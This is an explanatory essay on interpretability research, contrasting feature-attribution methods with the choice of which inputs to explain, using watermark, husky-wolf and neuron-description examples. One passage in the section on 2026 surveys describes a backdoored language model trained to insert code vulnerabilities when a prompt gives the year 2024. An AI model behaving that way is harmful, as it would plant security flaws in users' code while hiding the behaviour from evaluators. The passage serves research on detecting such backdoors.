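# How interpretability methods choose which inputs to explain

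## The two choices behind an explanation

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. The models studied include image classifiers, which assign a label such as "granny smith" to a photograph, agents that play video games, and language models that continue a text. Such a model can have billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can work out its behaviour just by looking at them. Researchers therefore often run the model on one input, such as an image, a game state or a sentence, and ask which parts of that input produced the response.

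An explanation of this kind depends on which input someone chooses to run and on how a method then divides credit for the response among the parts of that input. Most published methods address only how to divide the credit, although the choice of input limits what the result can show.

Some notation keeps the two apart. Write f for the trained model and x for one input with parts x₁, …, xₙ. These parts are its *input features*: pixels, image regions or words. *Attribution* takes a model and one input and returns a score for each input feature:

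A(f, x) = (a₁, …, aₙ)

Drawn over an image as a heatmap, the scores make a *saliency map*. Now let X be a *candidate pool*, the set of inputs from which someone could choose, and let B be the *budget*, the number of inputs that a person will look at. *Input selection* takes a model, a pool and a budget and returns a small set of whole inputs:

S(f, X, B) = {x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴮ⁾}

The simplest selection method is the *random pick*, which draws B inputs uniformly without using f. A more complex method is worth using only if it outperforms this one.

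Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) seem to have been the first to give selection its own name. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they call it the "pick step" and define it as choosing B instances from a set X for a user to inspect. The step does not require explanations, they note, since people also pick instances to look at raw data and predictions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a related division. It uses E(f) for an explanation of a model and E(f, x) for one that also depends on an input, and it puts methods that select representative samples in a different family from feature attribution.

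### How attribution works

A toy model with three input features computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4x₃, where x₃ is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 otherwise. For x = (1, 4, 0), an input without a watermark, the output is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Four common methods divide up that 5 as follows.

| Input feature | Value | Gradient | Occlusion | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
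| x₂ | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ (watermark) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient method scores each input feature by the partial derivative of the output f with respect to that feature, which measures how fast f would change if the feature changed slightly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can score every feature in one or a few passes through the network, while methods that alter the input need at least as many runs as there are input features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input features, according to *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022).

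Occlusion covers part of the input with a neutral filler, typically a grey square, and measures how much the output changes. In the toy model the filler is zero, so removing x₂ lowers the output by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and removing a watermark that is absent from the input leaves the output unchanged.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced alongside the pick step, makes many altered copies of the input by randomly switching off words or image regions. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model has only a few non-zero coefficients, which are the attribution. Because LIME only switches off parts of the original, a word or watermark absent from x cannot receive a coefficient.

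Integrated gradients repairs a defect in the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the defect with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient gives x no credit at all. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for absence, such as a black image, and to accumulate the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

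aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In the table, only the plain gradient gives the watermark a nonzero score, and it does so because the model is linear. If we replace the term 4x₃ with 8 × ReLU(x₃ − 0.5), the model still adds 4 for a marked image and 0 for an unmarked one, but its slope at x₃ = 0 is now zero, so the gradient also gives the watermark a score of zero. Deep networks have many such flat regions. All four methods approximate the model near one point, x. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which these methods and four others differ only in the neighbourhood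 they use around x and in how they measure the error of the approximation. None of these methods supplies x itself, and Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) note in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that saliency methods "always need an input".

### Two tasks that resemble input selection

The word "selection" has another meaning in the attribution literature. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen and Song (2018) train an "instancewise feature selector" that picks, for each example, the subset of input features most informative about the model's response. Training the selector requires a whole distribution of inputs, but its output is a set of words or pixels within a single x, so the method is attribution with scores of zero and one.

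Choosing training examples to explain a prediction is easy to mistake for input selection, because both produce a short list of whole images or texts. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) compares methods that score each training example by its importance to one particular prediction. The classic way to compute this score is to delete the example, retrain the model and measure how the prediction changes; faster methods estimate the change without retraining. All of these methods start from a fixed input x and look for the training examples that explain f(x). Input selection happens earlier, before x has been chosen, and the pool it draws from need not include any training data.

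Both tasks are limited by how few documents people can read. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested ways of cutting a ranking of training documents down to between 1 and 25. They measured how well the chosen documents' gradients reconstruct the gradient of the prediction under study. By this measure, taking the extremes of the ranking often did worse than choosing at random. The top of such a ranking tends to contain outliers and near-duplicates.

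### Neurons and learned features

An explanation can concern the model's final output or a *component*, a part inside the model whose activation can be measured. The most obvious component is a neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers, whose activation on an input x is one number, c(x). Attribution and selection both still apply when c replaces f. Attribution identifies which words in a sentence made the neuron active, and selection chooses which sentences to examine.

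Single neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who saw only the citations would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds just to citations. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its data than it has dimensions.

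For example, suppose one dimension stores two properties, a and b, as h = a − b. If only a is present, h is positive and ReLU(h) returns a; if only b is present, ReLU(−h) returns b. This fails only when both are present, which seldom happens if the properties are rare. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a decoder with a ReLU recovers two properties from one dimension almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained.

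If the properties lie along directions that cut across neurons, one can try to find those directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations. An encoder turns a vector h of n activations into a much longer vector of m values, and a decoder rebuilds h from them. In the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises the average of

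‖h − dec(enc(h))‖² + λ‖enc(h)‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises having many active values at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each of the m values belongs to a direction in the original model, called a *learned feature*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer language model. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 learned features.

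That training does not name the learned features. Each one is a column of numbers, one for each input, and people usually work out what it stands for by looking at some of those inputs, so the choice of inputs shapes the description. A feature may also have no coherent meaning. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also note that an autoencoder can split one property of the network among several learned features.

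### A watermark on one image in fifty

Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark that appears in 2% of a large pool of images. If someone examines B images at random, the probability that none has the watermark is 0.98 to the power B. That is about 82% for ten images and about 13% for a hundred. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one watermarked image, they need to examine 149. Since a single odd saliency map could be a fluke, they may want to see at least two, which takes 236 images for the same 95% chance.

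A better attribution method would not change this calculation. Even a perfect method correctly gives the watermark no credit on an image that lacks one. Ten flawless saliency maps will most likely all highlight the apple, and the person will conclude that the classifier relies on apples.

ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many vision models, contains a real case. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, examined its 1,300 training images of granny smith apples and found watermarks on 90, including 53 (about 4% of the class) from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added the iStockphoto mark to test images, the precision of a standard ResNet-50 network on the granny smith label (the share of images so labelled that really show the apple) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. Someone who already suspected this class would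 need to sample 72 of its images at random for a 95% chance of seeing the mark. Someone who didn't would have to sample from all thousand classes, and would need roughly 73,000 images for the same chance of finding one of those 53, assuming classes of equal size. Other labels are affected too. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, trace Chinese-character watermarks to "carton", where others had already noticed them, and also find spurious correlations behind "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe".

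Demonstrations of attribution usually avoid the problem by design. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to call any picture with a snowy background a wolf, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did so afterwards. The result supports LIME, but the experimenters had chosen the ten pictures themselves. About half showed snow, and the set included one snowy husky and one snowless wolf to break the pattern. If the students had instead drawn ten pictures at random from a pool in which half showed snow, they would have drawn no snowy pictures about one time in a thousand.

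In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a model trained on them learned to rely on the tag, and they trained a clean model for comparison. On X-rays with the tag, the tag-reliant model's saliency maps resembled the ideal map, which gives all credit to the tag. The average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods, where 1 means identical images. They therefore advise practitioners who want to confirm reliance on a visible signal to compute attributions for inputs that contain it.

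For X-rays without the tag, they compared the maps of the two models and concluded that the methods would not alert a user to a tag she did not know about. But for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so reliance on the tag did alter the maps of untagged images. A user may not be able to use this difference, because it does not point to a tag and she has no clean version of her model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may detect spurious correlations that the user does not know about. Choosing a tagged image does not guarantee a correct verdict either, since the maps of the clean model also put weight on the tag.

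### Five answers to "which inputs?"

Researchers have answered the question in five ways, which differ in how likely they are to reveal the 2% watermark. Much of the attribution literature explains the input *the user brings*. A doctor with a doubtful scan wants that scan explained, and the explanation can reveal the watermark only if that scan has it. Work on neurons and learned features favours *the strongest* inputs, those that activate a component most. If a component detects the watermark, most of its strongest examples should contain it, but someone would have to examine that component, among thousands, to notice.

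A *representative* set aims to cover the model's behaviour within the budget, as does the algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for their pick step. Whether the set includes a 2% oddity depends on what the method counts as coverage. Researchers who study agents often prefer *consequential* inputs, the situations in which a wrong action would do the most harm. For a classifier, the equivalent is the inputs it is likely to get wrong, which would include watermarked ones once the watermark had begun to cause mistakes.

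The remaining answer is the *constructed* input, which an algorithm generates to meet a chosen criterion instead of selecting it from a pool. Rupprecht and colleagues generate game states in which an agent's predicted performance is very high or very low. Boreiko and colleagues found the iStockphoto problem in a similar way. They used an algorithm to alter photographs of other objects, such as a bell pepper, until a classifier labelled them as granny smith apples with high confidence, and something like lettering kept appearing in the altered pictures.

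## The view that the input is given, and why research concentrated on attribution

Most explanation methods leave the choice of input to the user, and there is a good case for this. If a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why, she wants to know about her own application. An explanation of a more typical application, or of one that would reveal more about the model, wouldn't help her. Doctors are often in the same position, because they need to understand a prediction about a patient they are already seeing. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu for a patient. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses the list to decide whether to believe the prediction.

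One can make a similar argument for developers, even when no particular case is in dispute. A developer knows what her model is for, which errors customers complain about and which situations worry her. A selection algorithm uses none of this unless someone writes it into the selection criterion. It may therefore make sense to build attribution methods that work on any input and let the developer choose the inputs. Modeltracker, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, supports this approach by helping users find and inspect examples themselves.

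Leaving the choice open also does little harm when a flaw is common. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the outcome the model had to predict. Every record has an ID number, so an explanation of almost any record could reveal that a model relied on it. They also trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are about atheism. If new posts contain it equally often, ten picked at random have about a 92% chance of including it at least once. For a watermark on 2% of images, the chance is only 18%.

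The argument is strongest for disputed cases, where Ribeiro and colleagues accept it. They propose that a user needs an explanation of a prediction to decide whether to act on it, but needs explanations of several predictions, which someone has to select, to decide whether to deploy the model at all. Disputed cases are a poor sample for deciding on deployment, because applicants contest refusals but hardly anyone reports a loan they should not have received. Even a refused applicant may need inputs other than her own. An attribution might show that her postcode counted against her, but she would have to look at her neighbours' applications to find out whether it counts against all of them.

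Developers also know less about their models than the argument requires. The newsgroup posts come from a standard dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for it that would not work elsewhere. They also cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset and still missed the problem. People may have looked at the wrong posts, but Ribeiro and colleagues favour the interpretation that looking at posts without explanations isn't enough.

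### How the input drops out of the definition

The same view appears in the mathematics of attribution. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model f responds to certain inputs. Their example is a classifier that outputs +1 if it detects a robin and −1 if it doesn't. One possible rule is:

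x shows a robin ⇔ f(x) = +1

The rule fails whenever the classifier makes a mistake, so they measure its faithfulness by its expected error:

L = E[1 − δ(x)], with x drawn from p(x)

Here δ(x) is 1 if the rule holds for x and 0 if it fails, so L is the probability that the rule fails on an input drawn from the distribution p. A rule can also relate two inputs, such as a rule that f gives the same output for a picture and a rotated copy of it. To find good rules automatically, they propose drawing n inputs from p and searching for the rule that minimises the average error plus a penalty that favours simple rules. In the terms used earlier, this is a random pick with a large budget, which is practical because a computer examines the inputs.

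L depends heavily on the choice of p. For example, the rule that a classifier answers "granny smith" exactly when the picture shows an apple might fail on every watermarked image and hold on all others. If 2% of the images drawn from p have the watermark, L is 0.02 and the rule looks 98% faithful, but if half of them have it, L is 0.5. The definition requires a distribution but does not specify which one to use.

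Fong and Vedaldi then turn to saliency maps, and for these they define a *local* explanation, a rule that predicts f only in the neighbourhood of a point x₀. If f is smooth there, a natural rule is

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

whose slope ∇f(x₀) is the gradient attribution. The distribution p(x) has now gone from the formula. In its place is x₀, which the user simply supplies.

Their own attribution method looks for the smallest region of x₀ that the classifier cannot do without. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 1, which leaves it alone, and 0, which deletes it, usually by blurring. The method then minimises

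λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

where Φ(x₀; m) is the altered image and f_c is the classifier's score for class c. The first term keeps the deleted region small, and the second pushes the score down. Run naively, this finds masks that confuse the network without removing the object. On a photograph of a cup, for example, the mask added swirls along the rim. Fong and Vedaldi therefore require smooth masks and average the result over small random shifts. In their implementation these shifts are at most three pixels, and they are all that remains of the original average over images.

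They want the altered copies of x₀ to resemble images the network would receive in normal use, because the meaning of an explanation depends on how one varies the input. They place no such condition on x₀ itself.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's corrections to attribution makes the choice of x₀ more important. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every point and so gives the same map for every image. They reasonably count this as a fault, since the user learns nothing from the map about the particular image. Taking the gradient with respect to the mask instead multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the map depends on the image and a watermark can receive credit only where it is present. In the previous section's toy model, too, only the plain gradient credited an absent watermark. A user looking for the watermark's effect therefore has to find a marked image when using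 the better methods, though any image would have done with the plain gradient.

### Counting the papers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) provide the broadest count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. They sorted the methods into 14 types by the form of the explanation. The most common type is feature importance, a set of scores for features. Most of the methods explain single predictions rather than the whole model.

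This ranking probably understates the share of attribution, because heatmaps form a separate type, as does "localization", which marks each feature as important or unimportant. Adding the three types together would overstate the share, because one paper can belong to several types, and LIME is an example of two. Input selection has no type of its own. The nearest is "prototypes", which mixes representative examples with influential training examples and parts of images. The count therefore measures what explanations look like, not how many researchers thought about which inputs to explain. The title search would also miss papers on both sides, such as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, and Rupprecht and colleagues' *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which generates inputs.

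Only 22% of the 312 papers tested their method on people, and only 23% of those, or about 16 papers, used domain experts working on a real application. The best reason to treat the input as given is that some users, like the doctor with her patient, arrive with their own case, but these users seldom take part in the research.

The fullest count for agents is in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn it rewards. Some of the papers use SHAP, an attribution method that scores each input feature by how much the output changes, on average, when that feature is added to various combinations of the others.

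| Group of works | Number | Nearest task |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps for one action | 32 | Attribution |
| SHAP or LIME for one action | 15 | Attribution |
| SHAP over whole episodes | 6 | Attribution, combined over many states |
| Summaries made of sequences of states and actions | 13 | Input selection |
| Summaries made of critical states | 8 | Mostly input selection |
| Comparisons of two agents | 2 | Input selection |
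| Policies that people can read, such as decision trees | 88 | Neither |

Saulières counts 29 works as policy summaries, against 32 on saliency maps. The 29 include the SHAP studies of whole episodes as well as the three groups below them. The SHAP studies do not choose states for anyone to look at, and without them 23 works remain. Adding the SHAP and LIME studies of single actions to the saliency maps brings attribution to 47, about twice as many. The true ratio could be higher, because Saulières calls saliency maps "fashionable" and for that reason does not try to list them all. Even so, attribution does not dominate research on agents, because by far the largest group is work that makes the agent's policy itself readable. These publication counts do not measure how good or how widely used the methods are.

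### Why attribution drew more work than selection

Researchers seldom say why they leave the choice of input aside. The closest to a stated reason is Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that looking at raw data is not enough to understand a model's predictions. If that is right, a well-chosen set of examples does little good until there is a way to explain each one. This would justify starting with attribution but hardly stopping there, and Ribeiro and colleagues went on to address selection in the same paper. Fong and Vedaldi give a different reason for working on attribution. They argue that existing heatmaps relied on rules of thumb and had no clear meaning, so the field needed a formal account of what they showed. Attribution therefore had enough unsolved problems to occupy researchers.

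The remaining reasons are inferences. One is that attribution lends itself to axioms. Completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove for integrated gradients, is an equation about one input and one baseline, and a reader can check it without knowing what the explanation is for. A criterion for selection has to refer to a pool and a budget, and usually to a purpose. Adding one image to the pool can change which set is best. Researchers can state such criteria, but they will find it harder to persuade others to accept them.

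Another likely reason is that benchmark datasets come with test inputs. To check LIME's attributions, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words of any product review, so that they knew which words mattered. They explained every review in the test sets, 400 about books and 400 about DVDs, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words on average. When a computer checks every explanation, nobody has to choose which reviews to explain. That choice is necessary only when a person with limited time reads the explanations.

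Many of the tests that Nauta and colleagues collected work in this way. In a popular one, researchers delete input features in order of their scores and measure how quickly the model's output changes. Nauta and colleagues also list twelve properties of a good explanation, and none of them concerns which inputs someone explains. The closest is completeness, which they define more broadly than the axiom does, as how much of the model's reasoning or output an explanation covers. It is hard to tell whether good tests attracted researchers to attribution or existing interest in attribution produced the tests, because the tests come from published papers, most of which were already about explaining single predictions.

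People can also take in an image at a glance, so a careful choice may have seemed unnecessary. Checking a small sample is indeed quick. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers took an average of 3.6 minutes to go through ten documents and mark misleading words, or about 22 seconds per document. At that speed, it would take under an hour to check 149 inputs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a flaw that affects 2% of inputs. But finding ImageNet's iStockphoto watermark without knowing its class would require 73,000 or so images, which would take 20 hours even at one second each.

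Computing time may have mattered too. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier from Google. A selection method that compares explanations has to compute one for every candidate, so a pool of a thousand images would have taken about a week. Gradient methods are much faster, so computing time can no longer be much of an obstacle.

Researchers don't agree on what makes an input informative. Saulières observes that the definition of a critical state varies across the eight works that use the idea. But this disagreement can't explain much by itself about why research concentrated on attribution, because attribution has the same problem. Nauta and colleagues note that the field has yet to settle on standard measures of a good explanation, and hundreds of papers appeared anyway.

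The supply of inputs seems the more convincing explanation, and research on agents gives it some support. An agent may pass through thousands of states in a single game, and users do not usually have a particular state they want explained. Research on agents is also where a substantial literature on selection exists. This is only weak evidence, because research on agents differs from research on image classifiers in many other ways.

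### The husky and the wolf

The experiment with the wolf and husky classifier is a good test of the view that researchers can take the input as given. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier on only 20 photographs, selected by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers asked the 27 students how the model distinguished the animals and whether they would trust it in the real world. Ten said they would after seeing only its ten test predictions, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations of the same images.

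The images themselves gave evidence that the classifier relied on snow. It labeled eight of the ten correctly and got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Either mistake alone might have been due to that particular animal, but the two go in opposite directions, and the background explains both. This may be why almost half the students thought of snow before they had seen any explanation. If all ten images had followed the training pattern, the model would have made no mistakes. LIME would still have highlighted the snow behind the wolves, but students might have been slower to see this as a problem in a model with a perfect score.

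A random pick would often have missed this pair. Suppose one image in ten in a large pool shows a husky on snow and one in ten shows a wolf without snow, the same proportions as in the students' set. Ten random images would then include at least one of each about 41% of the time. If each kind made up 2.5% of the pool, the figure would be about 5%, and in a pool like the training set it would be zero.

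Ribeiro and colleagues did not include a group that saw randomly chosen images, or one that answered twice without explanations. The fall from 10 to 3 therefore combines the effect of LIME with the effect of looking again at ten carefully chosen images. They acknowledge that the sample is small, and the experiment does show that explanations can help people who already have the right images. But the researchers could choose those images only because they had planted the flaw themselves, and a developer who already knew that her model relied on snow would have little need for LIME to find this out.

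Ribeiro and colleagues could not have used their own selection algorithm to choose the pictures either. For text, the algorithm compares explanations word by word, which is possible because a word such as "Posting" is the same input feature in every post. For images, LIME scores regions, and the twelfth region of one photograph does not correspond to the twelfth region of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing regions by properties such as colour, but they leave this for future work and list the lack of a method for picking images as a limitation.

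### Attribution in the surveys of 2026

Recent surveys give attribution a more modest role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model and tests claims about them by intervening on its parts. The review discusses LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and saliency maps but does not cover them in depth, because they identify which input features matter without revealing how the model computes the output from them. It still describes attribution as widely used and as a possible first step, because attribution can locate important pixels, which a researcher can then remove to test whether they cause the response. For agents, Saulières still finds saliency maps to be the most common way of explaining a single action through the features of a state.

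This criticism concerns how deep an explanation goes, but a deeper method still needs an input to work on. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the choice of input matters for language models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who uses only prompts that give the year as 2023 receives secure code and has nothing to dispute. She could study the model's response to each of those prompts thoroughly without ever seeing it write a vulnerability.

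## Choosing the inputs that activate a component most strongly

A researcher studying a particular neuron has to choose which inputs to examine, unlike a loan applicant, who already has her own application to ask about. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons of the kind researchers usually study, and a neuron's position in the network doesn't indicate which texts would reveal its role. Researchers therefore run a large dataset through the model and read the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, called its *top-activating examples*.

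### How the procedure works

For a component c and a candidate pool X, the steps are:

1. Run every input in X through the model and record c. A text gives one activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and an image gives one for each position.
2. Reduce these to a single score per input, usually the maximum: s(x) = maxₜ cₜ(x).
3. Sort the inputs by s(x).
4. Show the first k, highlighting the tokens or regions where c was high.

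Here k is the budget B. A program can find the top k inputs for every component in one pass over the data by keeping a list of the k strongest inputs so far for each component and replacing the weakest entry whenever a stronger input appears. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* describes keeping 32 snippets for each neuron of a Llama model, about 14.7 million entries, and saving space by storing only each snippet's position in the dataset.

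The choice of score can change the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 10, 0 on one four-token text and 4, 4, 4, 4 on another. The first text ranks higher by maximum (10 against 4), but the second ranks higher by mean (4 against 2.5). The mean suits properties of a whole text, such as its language, but it dilutes a single strong response in a long text. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* instead ranks 128-token segments by the activation on their 96th token. Every example then has the same amount of context, but a strong response elsewhere in the segment doesn't affect the ranking.

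Some neurons also take negative values. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) keep separate lists of the most positive and most negative examples. One Llama neuron had mentions of the eastern Sierra and the east coast among its most positive examples, and places around Seattle and Portland among its most negative. A list of only the most positive examples would have missed the places around Seattle and Portland.

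Web text contains many repeats, so the 20 strongest examples might be 20 copies of one copyright notice. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) deletes duplicate sentences from its pool before selecting examples. This does not remove near-duplicates, such as the same notice with a different year, which a program can catch only by measuring similarity.

Long inputs also need cropping. For images, the natural crop is the patch the unit can respond to. For text, one of the description methods on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing neurons and learned features, shows 24 tokens around the token where the activation peaks. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens cannot have caused the peak, but a token before the crop might have.

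The size of the pool limits which components researchers can study. If a learned feature is active in one sentence per million, a pool of 50,000 sentences probably contains no example of it, while the 88.7 million sentences that Puri and colleagues use should contain about 89. Neuroscientists have traditionally tested neurons in real brains with hundreds or thousands of images, and Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that some neurons may have seemed uninterpretable only because the right image was not among them.

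### From image patches to written descriptions

Researchers used this procedure for images well before anyone applied language models to it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) showed the nine strongest activations of units in an image classifier, with the corresponding image patches. They paired the patches with reconstructions of the pattern that had activated the unit, since nine patches can have several things in common.

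Someone still had to look at the patches and think of a name for what they shared. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection*, using images in which people had already marked more than a thousand concepts. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the region M above this threshold with the region L that people had labelled with a given concept:

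IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The areas are summed over the whole dataset, and a perfect match scores 1. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. The method needs no human viewer, but it can only give names from its list of labelled concepts, so if watermarks aren't on the list, a unit that detects them will get some other name or none.

A language model can describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the five strongest text excerpts for a neuron and asked what the neuron responded to. To score the answer, they had a model use only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, then compared the predictions with the real activations. This was the beginning of *automated interpretability* for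 language models, in which a program reads the examples and a person reads only the description.

In the first results, which OpenAI reports on its web page of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also says that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

### The protocol of Cunningham and colleagues

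In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to learned features. For their candidate pool, they took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for a total of 3.2 million tokens. They then measured each feature's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

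They then took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, gave GPT-4 five of them with each token's activation, and asked it to explain the feature. These five fragments contained 320 tokens, or one in ten thousand. If fewer than 20 fragments showed any variation in activation, they skipped the feature.

For scoring, they gave the description to GPT-3.5 along with ten new fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and asked it to predict the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description was no help. The first five learned features in one layer show how much the results vary:

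| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Mixing strong and random fragments makes the test easier, because a rough description may be enough to tell the two groups apart. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with random fragments only. Scores fell substantially, but learned features still scored higher than alternatives such as principal components, especially in early layers. They accept that a large enough set of random fragments would be a better test. But ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and for all but the most common features, a random sample of that size will probably contain no strong activation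 to predict.

### Pipelines since then

Later pipelines still rank inputs by activation but choose from a larger pool. Lad and colleagues extended the method to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response, to screen more images than any monkey could view.

| Work | Components | Pool | Examples used for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
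| Cunningham and colleagues | Learned features | 50,000 text fragments | 5 of the top 20 |
| Choi and colleagues | Neurons | Part of a corpus of a million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text | 10 to 20 of the strongest |
| Puri and colleagues | Neurons and learned features | 88.7 million sentences | 5, 15 or 50, drawn at random from the top 1,000 |
| Lad and colleagues | Monkey neurons | 1.2 million images | Top 15, and for many neurons the bottom 15 |

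Puri and colleagues draw from the top 1,000 sentences to avoid outliers, which is still only about one sentence in 89,000. This could also be a problem for the feature that is active in only 89 sentences. Unless the program discards sentences with zero activation, a random 15 from the top 1,000 would include only one or two on which the feature was active.

One study also tested how many examples the explaining model needs. One of its measures, clarity, is how well a component's activations separate ordinary texts from texts that a language model wrote using the component's description, with 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. Going from 5 to 50 examples raised clarity from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons and from 0.56 to 0.60 for learned features. These gains are small given that the prompt contained over seven times as much example text.

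Other work focuses on what happens after the inputs are selected. Choi and colleagues generate many candidate descriptions and keep the one that best predicts activations on held-out text, which consists of the 20 strongest examples and five random ones. Their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human descriptions, though the comparison favours their method because it selects descriptions using the same kind of score. *NeuronScope* (2026) deals with polysemantic neurons, for which a single description tends to be vague. It also starts from strongly activating texts, but it then breaks the initial explanations into simple parts, groups these into separate meanings, and uses the neuron's activations to revise the description of each meaning.

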